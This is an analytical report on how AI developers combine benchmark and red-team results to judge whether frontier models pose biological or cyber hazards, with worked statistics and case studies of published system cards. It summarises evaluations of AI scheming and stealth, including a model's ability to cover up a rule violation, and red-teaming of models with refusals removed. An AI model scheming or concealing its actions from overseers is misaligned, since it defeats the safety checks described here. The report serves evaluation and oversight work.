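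The sample is more useful as a check on the benchmark, and it avoids the verification bias of examining only high scorers. If refusals had cut the benchmark's sensitivity to 0.50, five of the 59 low scorers would be hazardous, and 11 campaigns would have about an even chance of catching at least one. A single confirmed case would be good reason to recheck the benchmark before relying on it for the next model.

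Purely random sampling would work poorly for some developers. Microsoft, for example, builds many models for speed and efficiency rather than advanced ability, so a random draw from all its models would use most of the red-team campaigns on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. The developer could sample more heavily just below the cutoff, or among models that refused many questions, and give those results less weight when it estimates how many hazardous models the benchmark missed overall. Every low-scoring model would still need some chance of selection, because the estimate would otherwise leave out the models the developer thought were safest to ignore.

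## Weighing all the evidence together

The either rule and the both rule treat a model that only the red team flags the same as one that only the benchmark flags. But in the illustrative population, a red-team flag has a likelihood ratio of 14 and a benchmark flag only 2.25, so the first model is more worrying. A developer can instead judge all the results together, weighting each by its strength as evidence.

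### Two meanings of "weight of evidence"

The phrase has an exact meaning and a looser one. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, recalls the methods that Alan Turing devised for codebreaking in about 1941, when Good was his main statistical assistant. Turing multiplied the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. He worked with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence, and Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a later survey, gives its basic property:

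initial log-odds + weight of evidence = final log-odds.

Turing measured weights in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, three roughly double them, and one raises them by about a quarter, which Good thought was close to the smallest change that human judgement can detect. (Each of the bits in Kaur's calculations is worth about three decibans.)

Regulators also use "weight of evidence" to mean structured expert judgement. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), written for the European Food Safety Authority, defines a weight of evidence assessment as a process of integrating evidence to determine how well it supports each possible answer to a question. Either adding logarithms or holding a careful discussion among experts would satisfy this definition, so a developer who reports a conclusion based on "the weight of evidence"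 may not have calculated anything.

### The four possible results

The illustrative models start with odds of 1 to 9 of being hazardous, or −9.5 decibans. If the two tests err independently among models of the same true status, a developer can simply add the weight of each result to that figure:

| Illustrative result | Benchmark's weight | Red team's weight | Final log-odds (decibans) | Chance that the model is hazardous |
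|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | +3.5 | +11.5 | +5.4 | 78% |
| Only the red team flags | −7.8 | +11.5 | −5.9 | 21% |
| Only the benchmark flags | +3.5 | −5.0 | −11.0 | 7% |
| Neither flags | −7.8 | −5.0 | −22.3 | 0.6% |

When the benchmark clears a model that the red team has flagged, the clearance cancels about two-thirds of the flag's weight. The chance is therefore 21 per cent, compared with 61 per cent when the red team flags a model and there is no benchmark result.

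Turing also found a way to check likelihood ratios for mistakes. When a hypothesis is false, the ratios in its favour must average exactly 1. The benchmark gives 40 per cent of harmless models a ratio of 2.25 and the other 60 per cent a ratio of one-sixth, so the average is 0.40 × 2.25 + 0.60 × 1/6 = 1. If a developer's estimated ratios fail this check, the developer has made an arithmetical error or combined incompatible figures.

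Turing judged a planned experiment by the average weight of evidence it would give. By that measure, the red team provides 6.5 decibans towards the right answer for a hazardous model and 4.2 for a harmless one. The benchmark provides 2.4 and 3.3, respectively. The red team is more informative in both cases, though the benchmark may still give more evidence for the money.

If the two tests' errors are not independent, the developer has to interpret the second result in light of the first. At the maximum covariance of 0.07 among hazardous models, clean results on both tests leave a 1.9 per cent chance that the model is hazardous, three times the figure in the table. This is slightly higher than the 1.8 per cent chance after a clean benchmark result alone. The red team misses every hazardous model that the benchmark misses and wrongly flags a few of the harmless models that the benchmark clears,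 so hazardous models make up a slightly larger share of the models that pass both tests than of those that pass the benchmark.

The results also depend on accurate error rates. If lenient grading cuts the red team's specificity to 0.80 and the tests err independently, a model that only the red team flags has a 6 per cent chance of being hazardous, compared with 9 per cent for a model that only the benchmark flags. A developer still using the old figures would wrongly treat the red team's flag as the more worrying one.

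### Deriving the threshold from costs

A developer cannot decide what to do from a 7 or 21 per cent chance of hazard alone, because the right action also depends, as Good notes, on how good or bad the outcomes would be. For screening, the relevant figure is the loss ratio, which is the loss from clearing a hazardous model divided by the loss from flagging a harmless one.

If a model has a probability p of being hazardous, clearing it costs p times the cost of a miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false flag. Flagging is cheaper when

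p ÷ (1 − p) > 1 ÷ loss ratio.

The left-hand side is the odds that the model is hazardous. With a loss ratio of 10, the developer should flag any model whose odds are better than 1 to 10. The four results in the example give odds of 3.5, 0.26, 0.079 and 0.0058, so the best policy changes at four loss ratios:

| Loss ratio | Cheapest policy in the illustrative population |
|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | Clear every model |
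| 0.29 to 3.9 | Both rule |
| 3.9 to 12.7 | Follow the red team alone |
| 12.7 to 171 | Either rule |
| Above 171 | Flag every model |

At a loss ratio of 10, each miss counts as 10 false flags. Following the red team alone produces 4.5 false flags and three misses, for a total loss of 34.5. The loss is 38.8 under the both rule, 41.7 under the either rule and 46 with the benchmark alone. At a loss ratio of 20, the either rule has the lowest loss, at 44.7, and the loss from following the red team alone rises to 64.5.

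Following the benchmark alone never gives the lowest expected loss here. A developer willing to flag a model with a 7 per cent chance of being hazardous should also flag one with a 21 per cent chance, which means acting on the red team's flags too. But the benchmark alone can be best if the two tests share errors. At the maximum covariance among hazardous models, it is best for loss ratios between about 17 and 51, because the red team would add only false flags.

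The boundaries also depend on the prior odds. If half the models were hazardous, each boundary would be nine times lower, and the either rule would be best above a loss ratio of about 1.4. If only one model in 100 were hazardous, the either rule would be best only above about 139. Good warns that the starting probability can be hard to settle. An accused person is much less likely to be guilty if we treat them as a random member of the world's population than as a resident of the town where the crime took place. Similarly, a new AI model will seem more likely to be hazardous if the developer compares it with other leading models rather than with all new releases.

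Someone who considers a missed bioweapons risk 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should flag every model in the example, because even two clean results leave odds of 1 to 171 that a model is dangerous. A clean result from a third independent test, with the same error rates as the benchmark, would lower the odds to 1 to 1,026, just enough to justify clearing the model.

### Why graded results help

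With two yes/no results, this weighing only amounts to choosing among simple rules that the developer could have applied anyway. The results can combine in only four ways, and at any loss ratio the best policy is to rank those combinations by likelihood ratio and flag every model whose combination is above some cutoff.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all rules that flag a given share of harmless models, none catches more hazardous models than a rule that flags the results with the highest likelihood ratios. For example, the benchmark alone catches 9 hazardous models and flags 36 harmless ones. Flagging every model that the red team flags, plus a random 92 per cent of those that only the benchmark flags, would catch 9.5 hazardous models and still flag 36 harmless ones.

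To improve on these rules, the developer needs results with more than two grades. A pass mark of 60 per cent treats scores of 61 and 95 as the same result. The figures invented earlier for pass marks of 50, 60 and 70 per cent allow us to divide the scores into bands:

| Benchmark score | Hazardous models (of 10) | Harmless models (of 90) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of hazard if the red team flags | Chance of hazard if the red team clears |
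|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 7 | 18 | 3.5 | 84% | 11% |
| 60% to 70% | 2 | 18 | 1 | 61% | 3.4% |
| 50% to 60% | 1 | 24 | 0.38 | 37% | 1.3% |
| Below 50% | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A score between 60 and 70 per cent is not evidence either way, because a fifth of hazardous models and a fifth of harmless ones score in that band. With a single pass mark, the developer would have treated that score as a flag with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. The zeros in the bottom row come from the invented figures and are not safe to rely on in practice, so a developer should still flag a model with a very low score if the red team succeeds against it.

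At a loss ratio of 10, the threshold is a 9 per cent chance of hazard, so the best policy is the either rule with the benchmark's mark raised to 70 per cent. It catches 9.1 hazardous models and flags 21.6 harmless ones, for a total loss equivalent to 30.6 false flags, compared with 34.5 for the best policy at a mark of 60 per cent.

Red-team results could be graded too. A complete protocol that experts have checked is stronger evidence than a few useful hints, and a developer could give each its own likelihood ratio. But each extra grade adds another ratio to estimate from known cases, which are already scarce. With only ten hazardous models spread over four bands, the ratios above would be very uncertain even if the counts were real.

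### Double counting

Adding weights gives the wrong answer when results repeat one another. Suppose a developer runs three virology benchmarks with the illustrative error rates, and all three flag a model. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 11.4, which raises the chance of hazard from 10 to 56 per cent. But if the three benchmarks always agree, three flags provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is only 20 per cent.

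Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found a similar problem in a published safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Scheming is a different risk from misuse, but here too the evidence consisted largely of tests the model had failed.

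Eleven of those tests were meant to show whether the model understood its own situation well enough to scheme. In nine of them, it had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model that was poor at using software tools might have failed all nine for that reason alone, so the reviewers did not treat the failures as eleven independent pieces of evidence.

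### Combining probabilities from different sources

A developer may receive probabilities instead of test results. Suppose the benchmark team reports a 20 per cent chance of hazard and the red team reports 61 per cent. Each team started from the 10 per cent prior and used only its own flag. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right way to combine these probabilities depends on what they represent and how the sources are related.

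| Pooling rule | Result for 20% and 61% | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the odds, then divide out the prior odds once | 78% | Both reports start from the same prior and use independent evidence |
| Multiply the odds without a correction | 28% | As above, but only if the prior is 50% |
| Average the probabilities | 40% | Each report covers one of two equally likely cases, only one of which applies |
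| Average the log-odds (geometric pooling) | 38% | Both reports repeat the same evidence |
| Add the probabilities and subtract their product | 69% | Each report is the chance of a separate, independent event, and either event is enough |

If the two tests err independently, the first rule is correct, and it gives the same 78 per cent as adding the weights. Without the correction, the answer falls to 28 per cent, well below the red team's estimate, because the calculation counts the low prior twice.

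Averaging is appropriate when nobody knows which of two cases applies. Suppose a model scored low, but the testers did not record whether they had used a version that refuses dangerous questions. If the chance that the model is hazardous is 10 per cent for a version that refuses and 2 per cent for one that does not, and the two versions are equally likely, the overall chance is 6 per cent. Multiplying the two figures would make no sense, because only one of them can apply.

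Geometric pooling suits two analysts who have read the same red-team transcripts. If both report 61 per cent, the pooled figure stays at 61 per cent. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the prior odds would give 96 per cent, even though the second analyst added no new evidence.

The last rule in the table applies when a model could be hazardous in more than one way. If it has a 20 per cent chance of giving serious help with a virus and a 30 per cent chance of giving serious help with a cyberattack, the chance of at least one is 44 per cent if the two are independent. Without knowing how they are related, the developer can say only that the chance is between 30 and 50 per cent. Tammet and colleagues also give a formula for two conclusions that share an uncertain premise:

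c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂ ÷ s,

where c₁ and c₂ are the two probabilities and s is the probability of the shared premise. If both kinds of help would require the model to plan long projects, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it can, the overall chance falls from 44 to 38 per cent.

A developer may not notice that it has chosen the wrong pooling rule, because different rules often lead to the same decision. At a loss ratio of 10, all five results in the table are high enough to flag the model. At a loss ratio of 1, where the threshold is 50 per cent, averaging the reports would clear the model but multiplying the odds correctly would flag it. Past decisions made at one threshold are therefore a poor test of a pooling rule.

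### Weighing without numbers

The procedure in the European guidance does not depend on measured error rates. Assessors group similar evidence into lines, weigh each line, and then integrate the lines into a conclusion.

Hardy and colleagues ask assessors to consider three properties of the evidence:

- Reliability is how correct the information is. Errors in a benchmark's answer key make its scores less reliable.
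- Relevance is how much the information would help to answer the question if it were fully reliable. Accurate scores for writing phishing emails, for example, may have little relevance to the risk of an attack.
- Consistency is how compatible the different pieces or lines of evidence are.

The guidance also separates lines of evidence that can each answer the question alone from lines that can answer it only in combination. A benchmark and a red-team campaign that both test capability are of the first kind, so a developer can compare their answers directly. If the question is whether a release would be safe, evidence about capability and evidence about safeguards are complementary, so averaging them would be a mistake.

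Hardy and colleagues want assessors to conclude with the range of possible answers and, where they can, the probability of each. Assessors should reduce the range to a single answer only if they have agreed with the decision-makers how much support an answer needs. Choosing that level of support is a decision about acceptable risk, like choosing a loss ratio. For an AI developer, this would mean that evaluators report the chance of hazard and executives set the threshold, ideally before seeing the result.

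Two panels that follow the procedure may reach different conclusions. Hardy and colleagues ask for enough documentation that others could repeat each step, but they accept that results based on expert opinion will probably vary.

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried a method between calculation and open discussion. For each claim, two of them asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. They reported categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

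The researchers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth of top humans on the tasks in the safety case, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in actual use. The method also helped them tell strong tests from weak ones. Failure to cover up a rule violation was informative because the task combined several skills a stealthy model would need. Failure on a long strategic task was less informative because poor planning would have produced the same result.

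The two reviewers thought the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that "the outputs were not directly useful" and recommends the exercise only if time permits. One attempt by two people on a case about scheming is limited evidence about misuse screening. Still, misuse screening would face much the same obstacles, since its tests also overlap and may also measure the wrong thing.

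### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case has many parts, and doubts about them accumulate. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system could not give serious help with cyberattacks. The conclusion of this part depended on all seven of its components. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, a developer would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component, whether the calculation multiplies the seven probabilities or adds up the seven doubts. With 90 per cent confidence in each component, multiplication would give only 48 per cent confidence in the conclusion.

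The researchers expected such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. Like the reviewers of the scheming case, they found that trying to estimate confidence could improve an argument even when the estimates were doubtful.

They left open whether a developer could do better by supporting one claim with several arguments. In principle, the gain could be large. If either of two independent arguments would be enough, and the developer is 90 per cent confident in each, the chance that both fail is only 1 per cent. But two arguments about the same model may share an assumption. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a silent filter blocked dangerous answers during both illustrative tests, so that any model would have passed. Clean results on both would then leave a 1.5 per cent chance of hazard instead of 0.6 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining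 risk would come from the possible filter, so checking for one would probably be the developer's best next step.

A second argument can lower confidence in a safety claim even when it fully supports the claim. Bev Littlewood and David Wright, who study software reliability, demonstrated this with a mathematical model. It could happen in misuse screening because of the possible filter. After an AI model passes the benchmark, the chance that it is hazardous is 2.5 per cent. The red team then reports that the model never gave even a borderline answer. Suppose that only 2 per cent of unfiltered models, hazardous or harmless, would achieve this, but that a filtered model always would. The red team's report then makes a filter much more likely, and so makes it more likely that the benchmark result was worthless. The chance of hazard rises to 8.6 per cent, close to its value before either test.

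### The "2 out of 3" rule for skin allergy

Toxicologists have measured how well one simple rule for combining evidence performs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses it to predict whether a chemical is a skin sensitiser, meaning it can cause an allergy on contact. The prediction is whichever result at least two of three tests give. The DPRA measures how strongly the chemical reacts with protein fragments, KeratinoSens measures a response in cultured skin cells, and h-CLAT measures one in cultured immune cells.

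The OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) compares the rule and its component tests with results from mice for 168 chemicals, of which 135 were sensitisers. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Compared with mouse results, all chemicals | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
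| "2 out of 3" rule | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| DPRA | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| h-CLAT | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| KeratinoSens | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The rule catches only about five more of the 135 sensitisers than the DPRA alone, with the same specificity. If the three tests' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have caught about 83 per cent of the sensitisers instead of 74 per cent, so the tests probably tend to miss the same ones.

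The rule is more accurate when it can leave some chemicals undecided. Under the procedure in the first edition of the document (OECD, 2021), a result close to a test's cutoff does not count, and the rule classifies a chemical only if two tests clearly agree. This leaves 34 of the 168 chemicals undecided and raises balanced accuracy to 0.84 for the rest. But leaving out the DPRA's 12 borderline results also raises the balanced accuracy of that test alone, to 0.81. The rule is therefore about three points more accurate than the DPRA but leaves nearly three times as many chemicals undecided.

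The rule is also not the best choice for every loss ratio, because h-CLAT alone catches more sensitisers. In a population of 100 chemicals with 10 sensitisers, switching from the rule to h-CLAT would catch 0.7 more sensitisers but wrongly flag 16 more harmless chemicals. The switch would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 23 times as bad as a false flag.

All of these figures depend on the mouse results being correct, which is doubtful. On 56 chemicals with human data, the mouse test had a sensitivity of 0.94 but a specificity of only 0.22, although the specificity is based on the very few chemicals that were harmless to people. Against human results, the rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.83 and the DPRA has 0.82, so the rule's advantage is just as small. The human standard is also limited, since an expert group compiled 2,277 human test results but could settle the status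 of only 66 of the 196 reference chemicals.

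## What developers did when their evidence was mixed

Developers rarely say which rule they use to combine evidence. They publish system cards, reports that accompany a model's release and contain test results and a verdict. A reader can compare the results with the verdict to work out roughly which rule the verdict resembles. This comparison does not show whether the verdict was right, because there is no reliable reference standard for any of these models. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle whether the models it tested were hazardous.

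### OpenAI's o3 and ChatGPT agent

In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that its model o3 had not reached the High threshold for biology, at which a model meaningfully helps novices create known threats. In July it gave the High rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software. The two had similar results on the same four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Human comparison | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
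|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, single answer | 40% on average | Above | Above, but no higher than earlier models |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Best version 43% | Below both, though the highest of the models compared |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two | Between the two |
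| Long questions on making a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |

These four benchmarks were the only biological tests OpenAI listed for o3. OpenAI said o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered the risk limited because such experts already know so much. It also said several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. The decision to clear o3 most resembles the both rule, except that OpenAI reported no second kind of biological test, such as a red-team campaign or uplift trial, that could have confirmed the benchmark scores.

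OpenAI added expert testing for ChatGPT agent, and the results were mixed. Staff at SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that did not benefit much from searching several sources. On ten very difficult biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Two virologists then red-teamed it for about ten hours and found that it could handle complex requests in a single exchange, combining background knowledge, experimental design and protocols.

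Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had its refusals removed, and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it could significantly help people who already had laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills and that the agent's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced users by months. Since the High threshold concerns novices, the experts' assessment was weaker evidence for a flag than the average rating alone would be.

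OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It rated the agent High as a precaution, reasoning that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model past it. This resembles a weight-of-evidence judgement in which a model can be flagged on evidence well short of proof. OpenAI gave the same explanation when it treated GPT-5 as High.

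OpenAI did not take the same precaution for cybersecurity, where it rated the agent below High. The agent could not complete either of two simulated network attacks, even with hints, unless testers gave it part of the solution code. The cybersecurity results were consistent, so OpenAI had less reason to give a precautionary rating.

OpenAI was also better prepared to flag a model in July than in April. The o3 system card describes OpenAI as still increasing its investment in biological safeguards, while the ChatGPT agent system card describes safeguards already in use. A developer that has already built its safeguards loses less by flagging a harmless model, so flagging is worthwhile even when the chance of hazard is lower. The different verdicts on o3 and ChatGPT agent may therefore reflect OpenAI's better preparation as much as a change in the evidence.

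### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, between OpenAI's two decisions, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic mostly used what it calls rule-out tests, which aim to show that a model is below a threshold, rather than rule-in tests, which aim to show that it has crossed one.

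The evidence included a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans and separately red-teamed the model over three days.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold | Direction |
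|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.53 times the internet group's score | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant added risk from 5 | Clear, narrowly |
| Deloitte red team | Substantially more risk in some steps, but critical errors | None fixed | Flag, with doubts |
| First virology agent task | 83% | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Flag |
| Second virology agent task | 72% | Same | Undecided |
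| VCT | Above the expert average | 22.1% | Flag |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Beat experts on 17 of 33 questions | More than 80% of questions (27) | Clear |
| Evading DNA screening | No design both worked and evaded screening | One complete design | Clear |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on three | Human level on all four | Clear |

The either rule would have flagged Claude Opus 4 on this evidence. But it would also have flagged Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model in the same system card, because that model also beat the expert average on the VCT. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 for release without ASL-3 protections. It regarded the VCT as saturated because an earlier model had already passed the threshold.

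Sonnet 4 also answered 17 of the 33 bioweapons questions better than experts, so that test did not separate the two models either. The clearest differences were in the trial, where Sonnet 4 users scored 1.70 times as high as the internet group, and in the red team's report, which found no significant increase in harm. Sonnet 4 also scored lower on the two agent tasks, at 55 and 63.5 per cent, though both scores were in the range that Anthropic said required further evaluation. Anthropic seems to have given these three kinds of evidence the most weight, but it published no weights.

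The most revealing result is from the trial. Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. The small groups support this caution. Both average scores have a margin of 13 percentage points. If these margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below 2.8. A rule based on the upper end of the interval would have led to both of Anthropic's decisions. If the margins mean something else, both intervals would probably be wider, and Sonnet 4 might not have passed.

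Another reason Anthropic launched Opus 4 under the stricter protections was to develop and refine them before it needed them, as it explains in *Activating ASL3 protections*. Anthropic states in its report on the protections that it had not determined whether the model required them. The decision therefore did not follow from test results alone, though Ho and Berg later judged it largely justified.

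### Known and novel weapons in 2026

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its safety policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of how Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

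In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about CB-1 and CB-2 for Claude Opus 5. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, and released it with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

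Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 seems to reverse its approach to Claude Opus 4. In 2025, doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold was enough for Anthropic to flag it, but in 2026 similar doubt was not. The definition of the threshold explains part of the difference. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to the policy, CB-2 previously covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now covers only models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A model could easily give skilled attackers significant help and still fall short of that standard.

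Anthropic described the revision as a clarification. Whether or not Anthropic meant to raise the threshold, the new wording makes it easier to clear a model that helps experts without replacing them. CB-2 verdicts from before and after the change may therefore reflect different standards.

Anthropic later cleared Claude Mythos 5.1 at the CB-2 level after both automated tests and tests run by people. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers note that this verdict depended heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from May 2026. Of the simple rules, following the red team alone is probably the closest match to this decision, although the human evaluations may not all have been red-team campaigns.

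### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary evaluations and on expert assessments. Before it had finished testing the model, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including those in training.

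By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's newer, internal edition of ExploitBench contains 20 serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

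The benchmarks and the expert assessments both pointed to danger, so the "either" rule and the "both" rule would each have flagged the model in September. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because the assessments it described in its announcement covered one browser and one operating system, and it inferred from them that the model could attack many well-protected systems.

The August statement resembles the either rule more closely, because OpenAI acted on worrying early results without waiting for confirmation. If the later tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI would have lost only some weeks of work to unnecessary restrictions. Waiting could have left a dangerous model inadequately secured during that time.

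### How the burden of proof changes the outcome

A developer can require evidence that a model is not hazardous before clearing it, or evidence that it is hazardous before flagging it. Suppose the first standard requires a chance of hazard below 1 per cent, and the second a chance above 50 per cent. In the illustrative population, with independent errors, a model on which the two tests disagree has a 7 or 21 per cent chance of being hazardous, depending on which test flags it, so mixed results meet neither standard.

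A developer that must rule out danger before clearing a model will flag every model with mixed evidence, as it would under the either rule, whereas one that must show danger before flagging a model will clear them all, as it would under the both rule. Which burden of proof makes more sense depends on the loss ratio.

The same distinction can be applied to the real decisions. The middle two columns are inferences from what the developers published:

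| Model and threshold | If danger must be ruled out | If danger must be shown | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, High in biology | Flag | Clear | Cleared |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | Flag | Clear | Flagged |
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | Flag | Clear | Flagged |
| Claude Mythos 5, CB-2 | Probably flag | Clear | Cleared |
| GPT-6 Astra in August, Critical in cybersecurity | Flag | Clear | Restricted as a precaution |
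| GPT-6 Astra in September, Critical in cybersecurity | Flag | Flag | Flagged |

In the first five rows, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, and neither company applied the same burden every time. There can be good reasons to vary it, since a flag has more serious consequences for the company at some levels than at others, and less serious ones once the safeguards exist. But Anthropic describes its 2025 policy as one that "allows" it to use stricter protections than it is sure a model needs, which leaves it free to require proof of danger the next time.

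NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for rating ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. It considered this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies. However, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the release, points out a consequence of rating a model this way. OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. With ChatGPT agent, its argument relied on safeguards for the first time, so an error in testing them would matter much more than before.

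### The dispute over developers' discretion

OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound each test is. The strongest argument for such judgement is that tests can change or fail in ways a fixed rule would not account for. In April 2025, o3's best score for correcting protocols was 43 per cent, just above the median expert. By July, after OpenAI had removed more contaminated results, the score had fallen below the median of 42 per cent. A rule that flagged any model above the median would have flagged o3 in April but not in July, although the model had not changed.

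Other tests had similar problems. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent on questions about human pathogens and molecular biology, the agent apparently stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. OpenAI had also replaced its set of public hacking challenges with a harder one, on which models scored roughly 30 to 50 per cent lower. Anyone who compared the new scores with the old threshold would have thought the models had become much less capable. Experts who know about such changes can discount the affected results.

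But the same freedom lets a developer discount results it does not like. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4 against ASL-4, a higher threshold that concerns help for state weapons programmes. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model scored clearly below the level under which danger could be ruled out. On the other two, a substantial share of the outputs scored above that level. Anthropic said models could do well on some of the tasks by looking up published answers, and concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the ASL-4 threshold.

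This explanation may well be correct, since repeating a leaked answer is weak evidence that a model can analyse a new pathogen. But Anthropic had earlier treated a trial result below its ASL-3 limit as worryingly close, and here it treated results above the ASL-4 limit as not very concerning. Both departures from its limits may have been justified. Because Anthropic did not state how it weighted its evidence, an outsider could not have predicted either one and cannot tell how much worse the results would have had to be to change its conclusion.

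The developer also has an interest in the result. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems, so a company can lose customers by rating a model High or Critical. It therefore has a reason to look harder for flaws in tests that suggest danger than in tests that suggest safety. These cases do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic did so, and several of the verdicts disadvantaged the company that made them. The cases cannot rule out bias, however, because a biased judgement and an honest one can lead to the same system card.

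Developers could limit this problem without giving up expert judgement by stating before testing whether they need to show that a model is dangerous or rule that out, and by explaining each decision that departs from a threshold they chose in advance. Anthropic did much of the second for Claude Opus 4 when it explained why a ratio of 2.53 did not reassure it. Readers can disagree with that explanation, but they can see which result the company discounted and why.

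### What outsiders checked

Outside testers contributed to most of these decisions, but they often examined narrower questions than the final verdict. OpenAI gave American and British government institutes early access to o3 to test its biological capabilities, but did not include their findings in its account of the biological results. Pattern Labs, a security company, published more detail on cybersecurity. In its tests, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, which agreed with OpenAI's decision not to rate o3 as High in cybersecurity.

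For Claude Opus 4, Deloitte graded the planning trial and wrote its own assessment of the risk of releasing the model without ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also shared its complete results, including those too sensitive to publish, with its outside testing partners. For nuclear and radiological weapons, Anthropic relies on tests by the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level results to protect secret information, so even Anthropic cannot fully examine the evidence behind the verdict.

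OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. Its September announcement describes the expert-led assessments but does not name the experts. MCNAIR, by contrast, examined Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence, so it could question the reasoning but not check the confidential results.

None of these arrangements gave an outsider the final decision. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI seeks independent capability tests if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts to comment on the evidence. The group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.
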